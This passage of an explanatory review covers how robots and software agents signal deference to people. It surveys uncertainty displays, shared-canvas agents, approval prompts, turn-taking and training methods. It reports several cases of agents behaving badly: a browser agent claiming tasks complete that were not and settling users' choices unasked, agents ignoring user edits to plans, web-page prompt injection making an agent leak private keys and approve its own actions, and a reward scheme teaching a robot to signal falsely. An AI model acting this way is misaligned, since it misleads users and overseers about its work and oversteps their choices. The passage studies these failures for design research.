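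These values are only illustrative. People could also ask the model to explain or give it a better description, and the calculation treats both as refusals. They also judged recordings instead of playing the game themselves.

The model's uncertainty failed as a guide partly because it hardly changed when the board contained several lookalike pieces, even though errors then rose from 19% to 50%. It did rise when the instructions were vague. With lookalikes, the model tended to be almost as confident in one of them as in the right piece. Conformal prediction would not fix this. Calibration could lower the threshold until it included enough correct pieces, but the robot would then also ask more questions about easy choices.

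Models also rarely express uncertainty. In the same game, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) links this partly to training, since human raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct.

Showing uncertainty in finer detail does not necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often and did not help them find errors. Another format, which marked relations within the answer, led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches. Some users apparently relied on the uncertainty display instead of checking the answer.

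### Unsure about the world or about the person's wishes

A robot may be unsure which of two bowls to choose because it doesn't know which one its owner wants, or because its camera can't tell which one is metal. The scores could be 0.55 and 0.30 in both cases, and KnowNo would ask the same question. Only the owner can say which bowl they want, but they may know no more than the robot about which one is metal. One way to distinguish the two kinds of doubt is to consider whether the robot would still be unsure if it could see perfectly. If so, it needs to ask what the owner wants.

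When the doubt is about the world, the robot should usually check its own sensors before interrupting anyone. Pathak and Krishna include checking sensors as a third choice, with a penalty of 0.5 compared with 3 for asking a question. In their simulation, a classifier that used force readings from the robot's wrist and gripper identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time. Four of the six language models diagnosed these failures better than a simple baseline when they received the readings as text, although none got more than 55% right.

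If the robot still has to ask about the world, it must also understand the reply. In Pathak and Krishna's tests, a simulated person originally answered in the same words as the robot's list of causes. When they replaced those answers with everyday remarks such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", two of the four models did much worse. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy after a question fell from 79% to 54%.

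Doubt about what a person wants and doubt about a fact call for different signals. A robot can ask "Which bowl would you like?" when it needs someone to choose. If it says "I can't tell whether this bowl is metal", people know to look for themselves and not to assume that the robot has checked. If it only says "I'm not sure" or shows an amber light, they have to guess which of these it needs.

Asking people about their preferences can also make them less careful about facts. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two-thirds of the assistant's answers broke a stated requirement. In one, the assistant chose a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive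 when they needed it within one.

People who had answered the assistant's questions spent 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They accepted more of the flawed responses unchanged (52% compared with 39%) and more of the correct ones (76% compared with 61%), so they were more accepting overall and hardly better at telling good responses from bad. They accepted 60% of flawed responses when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else.

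The assistant had learned what people wanted by asking them, and many seem to have taken this as a sign that it also had the facts right. So a robot that asks its owner which bowl to use should also say if it hasn't been able to check that the bowl is microwave-safe.

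## Software agents in shared documents, screens and conversations

When a robot stops to ask about a bowl, people can see where it is standing. A software agent has no physical position, and it can change a file without anything moving on the screen first. A designer may discover that an agent was working on the same button only when the button changes under her cursor. Developers have to build signals into the software to give her the information she would have gotten from a robot's body.

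| In a corridor | On a shared screen |
|---|---|
| Where the robot is | A cursor or character beside the object the agent is working on |
| The robot's path | A stated plan |
| Right of way | A claim on an object, or a step that belongs to one party |
| Stopping at a doorway | A pause when the person touches the object |
| Backing up | Undo |

Some of these substitutes are more dependable than others. An agent usually edits a page through commands, so its cursor is only a picture and could hover over the header while the agent rewrites the footer. A pause is harder to fake because the agent has to stop working.

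A cursor doesn't help someone who cannot see it. *Morae* (2025) describes a browser agent for blind and low-vision people that plays one sound when it clicks, another when it types and a third when it needs an answer. Ten people who tried it rated their awareness of its actions at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, which showed its work as streamed images that a screen reader could not read.

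### Plans and claims

Showing people a plan lets them object before the agent starts work. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system of agents that browse the web and write code, the person sees a short list of steps in plain language, edits it and has to accept it before the agents start. In *Cocoa* (2024), a researcher opens the plan as a bulleted list inside her document and assigns each step to herself or to the agent. When the agent reaches one of her steps, it stops and the step turns orange.

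Unlike a robot that stops at a doorway, Cocoa also marks each step's status, with a bullet if nobody has started it, a spinner while it is running, a question mark if it needs the person and a tick when it is done.

In a laboratory study, sixteen researchers using Cocoa edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. Most gave the agent everything, including steps Cocoa had suggested they keep, partly out of curiosity and partly because the session was short. Seven then used it for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and working out what was new about an idea. The division of work that people accept in their first hour with an agent may therefore not be the one they want.

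An agent may not follow the plan it shows a person. The Magentic-UI team found that its agents often did more within a step than the step's description said. Three of the 12 people who tried the system complained that it did not take up their changes to the plan. One said that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". This is the closest on-screen equivalent of a false yield signal, because the agent shows the person a plan that includes their change and then carries on as before.

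### Working at the same time as CLEO

In Son and colleagues' first study, ten designers worked with an agent in Figma, a design program, where a small character floated beside whatever the agent was changing. All ten said this felt like working with the agent instead of handing it a job, and most wanted to join in once they could see where it was heading. But those whose edits the agent mishandled gave up, and six designers said that earlier experience with other agents had already made them reluctant to interrupt.

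The second agent, CLEO, works in cycles, up to ten for each request. In each cycle it chooses some operations, carries them out and checks the result. Son and colleagues added three checks:

1. Before it starts, CLEO compares the canvas with the way it left it, to find out what the designer did in the meantime.
2. While it works, it separates the designer's changes from its own.
3. It updates its plan only if the designer's changes conflict with the plan or point in a new direction. Otherwise it treats them as separate work.

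The team also instructed the underlying language model not to delete, revert or override anything the designer has modified, unless the designer asks.

Twelve professional designers used CLEO for two tasks: filling an empty section of a web portfolio and designing a start-up's web page from scratch. After a day's break, they watched recordings of themselves and explained what they had been doing. The team divided the sessions into 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request.

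| What the designer did during the turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 179 | 70.20% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 177 | 69.41% |
| Worked on the canvas alongside it | 86 | 33.73% |
| Gave it new spoken instructions | 68 | 26.67% |
| Stopped it | 18 | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn. They might ignore the agent at first, glance at it, then intervene to fix something. In 76 turns they left the agent alone throughout.

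Designers often worked alongside the agent for reasons unrelated to mistakes. In 37 turns they wanted to see or use a result early, in 25 they felt ready to polish details, and in 11 the half-finished design gave them a new idea. Each of these led them to work directly on the canvas. Falling quality (39 turns) and a misunderstood request (27) could also lead them to speak up or stop the agent. A more capable agent would make fewer mistakes, but people would presumably still want to intervene for the other reasons.

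Designers with no other work tended to step in by editing directly, and those with work of their own tended to speak. They stopped the agent when they didn't know how to correct it or thought it couldn't do the task. Four designers sometimes let a problem go because they were busy and correcting the agent felt like a burden, so an agent can't take silence as approval.

### What the agent should leave alone

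Every edit reaches the software as a change to the canvas, but the designers' edits called for quite different responses. Son and colleagues propose these:

| What the designer does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Copies an unfinished section to develop it elsewhere | Leave the copy alone and carry on with the original |
| Takes a finished piece for use in other work | Preserve that piece while finishing the rest |
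| Completes a step that the agent had not reached | Drop the step from the plan |
| Changes one element | Work out whether the change is meant for that element only or for others like it |

The last case is the hardest. Suppose a designer tightens the spacing under one of twelve captions. She may be showing what she wants for all of them, or this caption may be longer than the others. It is safer for the agent to keep her edit, leave the other captions as they are and offer to change them. If she does want them changed, she only has to say one more sentence, whereas she would have to repair eleven captions if the agent wrongly changed the others.

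Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *DuetUI*, take the opposite approach. Their agent builds an interface for a task such as planning a trip, and treats the person's changes to it as guidance for its next step. They report that this made 24 users more efficient. In an earlier study with 12 people, everyone had worked out what they wanted gradually, by reacting to a first version. But in DuetUI the person and the agent are building one interface for one task, so an edit nearly always concerns the agent. On a canvas where people also keep their own work, it would often be wrong to assume this.

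People could also tell the agent directly where to work. Four of CLEO's users wanted to pick up its character and move it away from their area or next to something that needed attention. Son and colleagues also suggest that an agent could finish its current operation and pause when the person's cursor approaches the thing it is working on, much as a robot might slow down when someone nears a doorway. Neither idea has been tested, and the cursor is an unreliable signal because people also move it when they are only looking.

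The second study did not include the first agent for comparison, so it can't show how much of the designers' willingness to step in was due to CLEO's checks. And because CLEO always gave the designer's edits priority, the study can't show when designers would have preferred the agent to finish first.

### Pausing when the choice belongs to the user

Sometimes an agent is about to make a decision that belongs to the user, and the user doesn't know there is one to make. Morae began with a field study in which blind and low-vision people used an existing browser agent. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but only 189 of them were. In 182 of the others, the user had left something open and the agent had settled it without asking. When someone asked for the cheapest sparkling water, for example, the agent picked one of several flavours that shared the lowest price. Follow-up interviews showed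 that in 95% of such cases participants had been unaware of the alternatives, which a sighted user might have noticed on the page.

Morae tries to detect these moments by checking at each step whether several options fit the request or something is missing. If so, it checks that it has enough detail for the person to choose sensibly, and looks for more if it doesn't. It then pauses and shows the options as buttons and text fields. Without this check, it could ask about flavours before finding out which ones were in stock.

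The team tested this on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, running each task three times. To succeed, the agent had to pause at exactly the right step, or finish without pausing if no choice was open.

| | Pause needed | No pause needed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told in its instructions to pause when unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |

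Morae's overall lead of two points is small and depends on the mix of tasks. If only a quarter of them had needed a pause, Operator would have led by about 54% to 50%. Both agents are also old (Morae ran on GPT-4o, from 2024), so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The first row still shows that simply telling an agent to pause when the user's preference is unclear worked badly.

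Morae's pauses lengthened tasks for ten blind and low-vision users, to an average of 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator. But users made about four choices that matched their preferences with Morae, compared with three with Operator, and all ten preferred Morae. One would have been happy with fewer pauses but thought others might want more.

### Taking over and handing back

CowPilot, a browser extension, highlights what it is about to click, explains why, and gives the user up to five seconds to object. If they don't, it goes ahead. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, compared three ways of doing 27 web tasks.

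| | Tasks completed | Steps by the person | Steps by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 0 |
| Agent alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| Both | 95% | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Both, with a much weaker model | 81% | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The person and the stronger agent together did slightly better than the person alone (95% versus 89%), and the person took about a ninth as many steps. But that difference is only one or two tasks, and the people in the test were three of the system's designers, who knew when to distrust it. With the weaker agent, the team did worse than a person alone.

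Those figures also depend on someone watching. Silence during the countdown counts as consent, so a user who has stepped away approves everything. The countdown suits clicks that are easy to reverse, but it would be a poor way to approve a payment.

Users who take over from an agent also need a way to hand the task back. When a CowPilot user pauses the agent, the extension records what they do on the page and translates it into the agent's list of actions. After the user presses "resume", the agent can see what they did and continue from there. Without this record, the agent might repeat or undo the user's correction, as Son and colleagues' first agent did.

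People differ in how they use these controls. In a follow-up study, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 sessions in which 20 people worked with CowPilot, and sorted the users into four groups. The first group hardly ever stepped in. The second stepped in rarely and late, then kept control to the end. The third alternated with the agent throughout, and the fourth made short corrections early on and handed control back. People stepped in because the agent had made a mistake or got stuck in a loop, because it had missed a preference, often one they had not stated, or because it could not get past an obstacle on the website, such as a CAPTCHA.

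If an agent could predict these moments, it could ask only then. The team trained models on the recordings to do this, but the task is hard. People stepped in at roughly one step in seven. The best model predicted 85.3% of steps correctly, the same as a model that always predicts that no one will step in. The team therefore also used a score that combines the share of interventions a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, where 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.30, and asking at every step scored 0.26. The best model did clearly better on a measure of timing that penalises early false alarms (0.30 compared with 0.15).

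Sixteen people nevertheless rated an agent that asked only at the predicted moments 36.8% higher than earlier users had rated the original CowPilot. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, so the comparison is mostly between different people. The new agent also interrupted less, and people may have rated it higher for that reason rather than for the accuracy of its predictions.

Magentic-UI's agents may hand control back to the user and ask for help only after they have tried and failed, or when the task itself is unclear. The team tested the system on 162 research questions, with a language model playing the user. Alone, it answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user who had a human-written solution plan, it answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in 10% of tasks. The 10% understates the user's part, since the simulated user could also correct the plan at the start and supplied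 the final answer in 18% of tasks when the agents had none.

When an agent hands back control, it should state what it has changed, what it was trying to do next and what it needs, because the person may have been away for an hour and would otherwise have to reconstruct this from a log. Of the 12 people who ran three Magentic-UI tasks at once, some found it easy to resume a task because the system summarised what it had done, but two struggled to work out where things stood. Two also found the red dot that marked a task needing attention confusing.

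Undo is the last resort, and it is harder on a shared canvas than on a private one. Suppose the agent recolours twelve buttons and the designer then rewrites the text on one of them. If she restores the earlier version of the page to undo the agent's work, she loses her own text too. The software has to reverse the agent's changes and keep hers, which again requires a record of who did what. Four of Magentic-UI's users wanted to go back to a finished step, change it and run the task again from there. Cocoa allows this, but it replaces the later steps, which some researchers were sorry to lose.

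### Approval prompts wear out

Coding agents most often defer by asking permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to request approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, users were approving 93% of prompts early in 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the figure at 97% by August.

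If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a careful reader would approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Showing people commands they ought to refuse gives better evidence. The developer site Hyrax reports a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands, with no decline from fatigue.

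These figures allow a rough comparison between asking before every command and asking only before irreversible ones. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in a session, ten of them can do lasting damage, and the last of those ten is a mistake. If the agent asks every time, the user sees that prompt after more than 50 others and has about a 5% chance of stopping the mistake. If it asks only about the ten, the user sees the prompt after only nine others and the chance is about 17%. That is more than three times as high, but the user would still miss about five such mistakes in six.

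So showing fewer prompts helps, but it can't be the main defence against dangerous commands. Users seem to look harder at plans. Hyrax reports that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, and concludes that people read plans carefully but click through prompts by reflex. Plans also give people more to disagree with, so the contrast with prompts is weaker evidence of careful reading than it looks. Still, it fits the experience with Cocoa, whose users changed a third of the steps.

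Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether they can be undone. Its developers label each type in advance. Scrolling never needs approval and uploading a file always does. Clicking a button might, so a language model judges each click. The 12 users broadly agreed with the principle but not with the system's choice of which actions needed approval. Six thought it pointless to approve adding something to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had requested. Four wanted a third option, besides yes and no, to say what the agent should do instead.

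Disclosure has to count as irreversible, even when the agent has only read a file and changed nothing, because nobody can take back a password once a stranger has it. When the team switched off the system's protections, instructions hidden in web pages got it to send out private keys, log into its own control page and approve its own actions. An approval prompt offers no protection if the agent can answer it. With the protections on, none of the team's 24 attack scenarios succeeded.

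Anthropic has moved most approvals in Claude Code from the user to software. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in March in which the agent makes permission decisions and safeguards check its actions before they run. In August this mode became the default for individual and team plans, but large companies and API users still have to switch it on. If the safeguards block three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Prompts that appear only then are rare and follow unusual events, so people have more reason to read them.

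The company has an interest in this conclusion, because agents that ask less get more work done. It says that teams using the mode complete about 25% more code changes, though teams that chose to adopt it may have been more productive anyway. A classifier also can't replace prompts that ask what a person wants. It can detect that a command would delete a database, but it can't determine which flavour of sparkling water someone likes or whether a designer wanted all twelve captions changed. The agent still has to ask the person those questions if the answer could change what it does.

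### Taking turns in conversation

People who talk to each other settle who goes next many times a minute, mostly without noticing. In 1974 Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson, who founded the study of conversation as an orderly activity, described the rules. They apply whenever the current speaker reaches a point where the turn could end:

1. If the speaker has picked out someone, for instance by asking them a question by name, that person speaks next.
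2. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on.

The first rule is easy for an agent to follow. CLEO's users called it by name, which signaled that the next move was its own. The second rule is a problem in a group because it rewards speed. If someone asks five colleagues and an agent "Where should we hold the meeting?", a fast agent can answer before anyone else speaks. It will do so every time, taking every open turn without breaking a rule. An agent that defers should answer promptly when someone addresses it, but hold back when a question is open to everyone so that a person can go first.

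An agent must be able to choose to hold back. Most chatbots reply once to each message and otherwise stay silent, so they have no way to wait or to speak first. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) gives agents two extra actions, one for sending a message and one for waiting. The person and the agent share a text editor or a data notebook, and either can write, edit or send several messages without waiting for the other. The software notifies the agent when the shared work changes, when a message arrives and when nothing has happened for a while.

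Adding these actions was not enough by itself. In trials with simulated users, agents that could collaborate usually finished fewer tasks within the step limit than agents working alone. The most frequent problem was ignored messages, at 46%. An agent that keeps typing while someone is telling it to stop fails at the simplest kind of deference. The team then made the agent decide whether to act, speak or do nothing before choosing a specific action. This generally improved the finished work. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of travel plans completed also rose from 68% to 94%, but with other models the completion rate rose only slightly or fell.

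Ninety-nine people then worked with such an agent in 150 sessions. The joint result beat an autonomous agent's result for the same request in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of literature reviews. These figures show the value of working together more than the agent's skill at taking turns, because the people contributed their own knowledge and edits. People changed the shared work directly in 21% to 32% of their actions and used conversation for the rest.

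The team also measured how evenly the two parties took the initiative, meaning who proposed the next step or established what they both understood. If one party makes a share p of these moves, the score is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 when both contribute equally and 0 when one party does everything.

| Task | Initiative score | Equivalent split | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
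| Travel planning | 0.88 | 30 to 70 | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 0.74 | 21 to 79 | 4.06 |
| Literature review | 0.63 | 16 to 84 | 3.06 |

People were happiest with data analysis, even though it wasn't the task where initiative was shared most evenly. The agent wrote and ran most of the code while people posed new questions. They were least happy with literature reviews, where they knew the field, had firm views about how to organise it and often had to direct the agent step by step. An equal share of the talking is therefore a poor target. People seem to care less about who leads than about having to keep repeating themselves.

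Bad timing is more disruptive in speech, since two people can type at once but can hardly listen while they talk. If someone starts speaking over a voice agent, it should normally stop. It also has to tell an interruption from a murmured "mm-hm", which invites it to continue. Stopping the voice doesn't necessarily stop the work. CLEO's users could give it new instructions while it was busy, but it took them up only in its next cycle. An agent should stop working before it says "OK, I'll stop", because making three more edits afterwards would mislead the user.

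Two of Magentic-UI's users wanted the agent to collect its questions and ask them in one interruption. This works when the answers don't depend on each other, as with budget and diet in a restaurant search. It works badly when the first answer makes the second question pointless, or when the agent would have to keep working from a guess while it collects questions.

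## Training machines to give way

CLEO left designers' edits alone because its developers had written an instruction to do so. Engineers also set the distance penalties in a robot's planner by hand. Rules like these cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so many developers train machines to behave well around people instead. They can give a machine recorded encounters to copy, a score to maximise, a judge that chooses between its options, or written principles. What the machine learns depends on exactly what the training rewards, which is often something other than giving way.

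### Copying recorded encounters

The most direct way to train a robot to give way is to have it imitate a human operator. Each training example records what the robot's sensors detected, where it was heading, and what its operator did next. The model uses the first two to predict the robot's next few positions, and training reduces the distance between those positions and the operator's path.

Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026) describe two datasets of this kind in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*. SCAND contains sensor recordings from robots that people steered around campuses by joystick. MuSoHu records people walking among others, from the walker's viewpoint. A walker can turn sideways to let somebody squeeze past, which many robots can't do. The passers-by in MuSoHu were also reacting to a person rather than a robot.

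Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *HUMAIN*, trained a navigation model on about 12,000 samples from SCAND. A large teacher model first learned from images and 3D skeletons of the people in them. A smaller student model then learned to match the teacher's internal representation from camera images alone, so that it could run on a robot. The student model uses 1.5 seconds of images to plan the next 3 seconds. On about 2,000 samples from a different robot, its planned positions were on average 0.58 metres from the operator's, compared with 0.75 metres for the best of four earlier methods.

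An error of 58 centimetres is still large when people are comfortable with a robot passing about 80 centimetres away. Part of the improvement probably came from the goal, which HUMAIN received as coordinates and three of the models it was compared with received as an image. The skeletons contributed little, since a student model whose teacher had never used them did almost as well (58.5 centimetres compared with 57.8). In staged encounters, the robot steered left for a person approaching diagonally from the right, and right for one approaching from the left, but Song and colleagues give no counts.

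The measure also treats the operator's path as the correct answer. A robot that waited for someone would score lower wherever the operator had pushed ahead, and Song and colleagues warn that the recordings may reflect operators' own preferences. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Act on What You See* that the operators almost never stop in SCAND's demonstrations. HUMAIN's training set may contain even fewer stops, because the team left out scenes in which the robot barely changed direction, and a robot waiting at a doorway doesn't turn. A model has little chance of learning to wait by imitating so few examples.

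### Treating people differently from bins

Wang and colleagues tested whether OmniVLA, a vision-language-action model trained by imitation, treated people differently from objects. The model takes images and a goal or instruction and outputs movements. The researchers took images from SCAND and digitally replaced the pedestrians with bins, hydrants and other objects in the same places. The model left more room for the person in 52.8% of pairs, about what chance would produce. Contrast made more difference, with the model taking a wider path around the same pedestrian when the pedestrian stood out more from the background.

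Yet a simple classifier could distinguish people from objects using the model's internal activity, and another could detect approaching danger with about 74% accuracy. The model had the necessary information, but imitation training had not connected that information to the robot's movements.

The team's remedy, SALSA, adds two training stages. The first uses about 26,700 matched pairs of images and penalises the model unless it leaves a person at least 15 centimetres more room than an object. The second looks about a second ahead in each recording and uses the closest distance to any obstacle to determine what the model should learn.

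| Closest distance in the next second | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|
| More than 30 cm | Follow the operator's path |
| 15 to 30 cm | Take the clearest of 25 possible paths, at 30% of the speed |
| Less than 15 cm | Stop |

This supplies the stopping that the operators didn't demonstrate, and nobody has to label the images by hand.

The team tested SALSA on 4,902 frames from recordings it had kept out of training. The number of frames in which the planned path came within 60 centimetres of an obstacle fell from 2,460 to 334. The model also left more room for the person in 93% of pairs, but the average difference was 4.5 centimetres, which a pedestrian would probably not notice.

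When Wang and colleagues ran the model through whole recordings, it never stopped. They count this as a success because the robot kept moving towards its goal, but a robot that never stops can't wait for anyone. They then tried the model on a real four-legged robot, with a person who walked up and stopped in front of it. With SALSA, the robot turned aside earlier and reached its goal in all five trials without a collision, while the original model reached it once and collided once. This shows that the robot can go around somebody who is standing still, but the team acknowledges that it has not evaluated yielding or negotiation.

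### Rewards for keeping to the pavement

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it in *SocialNav* because they think imitation copies outward social behaviour without the reasons for it. Their model learned first from 2 million paths reconstructed from internet videos and 1.7 million simulated ones, then from 340,000 paths driven by real robots, and finally through reinforcement learning in a simulated city.

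The main reward depends on D, the average distance between the robot's path and the nearest ground that pedestrians should not walk on. It compares D with the same figure for an expert's path:

social reward = 2 × σ((D − D of the expert) / 0.5)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two distances are the same. This term is 1 for a path with the same clearance as the expert's, 1.46 for a path with half a metre more, and 0.54 for one with half a metre less. Other terms reward similarity to the expert's path, smooth movement and progress.

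None of these terms refers to people. The distance term measures how far the robot is from roads, lawns and flower beds, so it could cut in front of a wheelchair user without reducing its social reward. Where a pavement runs between a road and a lawn, the robot earns the highest reward by driving down the middle, which is where the vice mayor of Coral Gables complained that delivery robots drive.

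The reward taught the robot the behavior it measured. In 180 simulated tasks, SocialNav reached its goal 86.1% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the best earlier method. A run could include two collisions and still count as a success. The compliance score is the share of the distance that a robot travels on permitted ground, with failed runs counted as zero. SocialNav scored 82.5% and the earlier method 36.1%, but much of that gap comes from the earlier method's failed runs. Dividing each score by the success rate gives about 96% and 76% for successful runs. When the team removed the social reward, SocialNav's compliance score fell to 61.4%. In real-world tests at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall, SocialNav reached its goal in 51 of 60 runs, compared with 37 for the earlier method.

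To train a yielding signal this way, developers would also need simulated people who react to the robot. The pedestrians in Guo and colleagues' tests followed their own routes whatever the robot did, so a clear signal would have scored no better than no signal.

*SocialNav-MoE* (Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao, 2025) trains a model by rewarding sentences instead of paths. The model takes an image from the SNEI dataset and states in words what the robot should do. The reward is higher when this statement resembles a reference answer. One older method of measuring resemblance counts shared letters. If the reference is "turn right", the answer "turn left" contains four of its seven different letters and earns 57% of the reward, although it would send the robot the wrong way. Kawabata and colleagues use a score that compares meanings, and it worked better. This score may still be too high for opposites,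 since "left" and "right" appear in much the same contexts.

On 60 test images, SocialNav-MoE scored 0.506 for similarity to the reference answers, compared with 0.254 for GPT-4o. The comparison favours SocialNav-MoE, which had learned the annotators' phrasing from 265 other images in the same dataset. Similarity between sentences is also weak evidence that a robot would give way to people. SocialNav-MoE's clearer advantage is speed, at 1.7 answers per second compared with 0.2 for GPT-4o.

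A model can also describe an encounter well and then choose the wrong action. Xiao and Yamasaki (2026), in *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, found that training on such datasets improved models' descriptions of a scene much more than their choice of action. Three small models trained on SNEI chose the reference action in only 42 to 48% of test images. Without this training, GPT-4o chose it in 55% of images, and in 63% with the best prompt, a difference of five images. If a robot using such a model read out its description of a person about to cross, people could easily take it as a sign that the robot would wait.

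### A judge that picks the path

A vision-language model can leave the steering to other software and only choose between routes. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, built such a system for Boston Dynamics' Spot robot. It works in four steps:

1. The software maps obstacles and predicts where people will walk over the next 2.4 seconds.
2. A planner finds collision-free routes to the goal, including detours, and keeps three to six that differ clearly.
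3. It draws the routes on the camera image and numbers them, and the model picks one.
4. A controller follows the chosen route, sets the speed and avoids people along the way.

The model learned to choose routes by training on 4,851 images from SCAND. GPT-4o had picked the best route for each image and given a reason, so the etiquette the model learned reflects GPT-4o's choices rather than the views of the people in the pictures.

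Fang and colleagues staged four scenes and ran three trials of each. A person on a ladder wiped a glass wall, two people talked as they walked, two people took photographs, and several people queued at a vending machine. Spot never cut through a group or went under the ladder. In the scene with the two talkers, it reached its goal in an average of 28.5 seconds. A system that detects groups and steers around them took 38.3 seconds, including 1.35 seconds between the talkers. Another system, which uses a vision-language model to choose each movement, didn't pass between them, but it stopped and turned in place in front of a pedestrian, blocking that person's way, and never reached its goal.

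Twelve staged trials can't show how the system would perform on a street. Fang and colleagues list several ways it can fail. The model uses only the current image, so it can miss the end of a long queue. It can also make mistakes when several activities happen at once, and the planner may discard the best route before the model chooses.

Each of the model's options is a route to the goal, so waiting isn't one of them. The controller sets how much of the avoiding the robot does. The standard method splits this equally between robot and person. Fang and colleagues changed the split with a hand-written formula, the part of the system closest to deference, which makes the robot do more when a pedestrian approaches from certain angles.

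All these systems learn only to choose a path or an action, and none learns to give an explicit signal. Some of the models write explanations, but these are meant to improve the model's choice, not to inform pedestrians. Robots that copy human operators may pick up some implicit cues, such as moving over early. But none of the training scores includes a measure of whether an observer can read the robot's movement, such as Dragan and Srinivasa's measure of legibility.

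### Written rules for language models

Developers of software agents can write down a principle and train the model on it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic does this with a document it calls a constitution. During training, Claude uses the document's principles to criticise and revise its own responses. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic also uses the document to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses.

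Suppose Claude drafts a response that replaces a designer's caption with its own. If one principle is to respect people's decisions, Claude's criticism of the draft should point out the problem, and its revision should keep the designer's caption. Training on the revision then makes Claude more likely to leave such choices alone. But the method depends on Claude applying the principle correctly. If it judges that the designer would have preferred its caption, training will reinforce replacing the designer's caption.

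OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) suggests several ways to limit the harm from an assistant's mistakes, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and "providing users with the information they need to make their own informed decisions". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions are incomplete, an agent should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

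These aims can conflict. The shopping agent in the Morae field study filled in a detail by picking a flavour of sparkling water. The side effects were trivial, but the choice belonged to the user. An agent that follows both passages still has to decide when it may fill in a detail and when it should pause.

The evidence that models follow such rules is limited. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude’s Constitution* that "Claude’s behavior might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals", and promises to be open about the differences, for example in the system cards that describe its models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. The Model Spec also covers honesty, personality and style, so an overall score could rise even if agents overwrote people's work as often as before. The Morae team's results suggest that it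 is especially hard to make agents pause with a written rule, although that rule was only in the model's prompt, and training may work better.

Written rules also differ from the robot methods because a language model's training covers its signals as well as its actions. Whoever scores a response can read "I'll leave that to you" but may never open the file to check whether the agent left the work alone.

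### Paying for the signal

Rewarding a robot for signalling that it is giving way can teach it to signal falsely. Suppose a developer gives the robot 1 point each time it signals and deducts 0.2 points for the delay if it waits. The robot then scores 0.8 if it signals and waits, but 1 if it signals and keeps going. If the developer also deducts 5 points for a false signal, the robot scores −4 for signalling and keeping going, so it does better by waiting after it signals.

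| What the robot does | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Signals and goes | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| Signals and waits | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Goes without signalling | 0 | 0 |
| Waits without signalling | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Without a penalty for driving on after signaling, the robot earns the most reward by telling people to go first and then driving on anyway. Nobody intended this, but the developer rewarded the signal while making the robot lose reward for waiting. With the penalty, the robot earns the most by signaling and then waiting.

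The penalty makes the signal honest, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will give way. If the robot is in a hurry and waiting takes 1.5 off its score, it gets −0.5 for signalling and waiting but still gets 0 for going without a signal, so it goes first without misleading anybody. To prevent that, the developer has to add a second penalty for taking the person's turn. A penalty of 3 would reduce the score for going without a signal to −3, and waiting would again be best.

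If the robot gets a point for signalling, it can collect points in an empty corridor by signalling and waiting for no one. It would be better to reward the robot when a person with priority gets through quickly, so that signalling would raise its score only if it helped. But this requires training with real people, or with simulated ones who react to signals as people do.

### Flattery and servility

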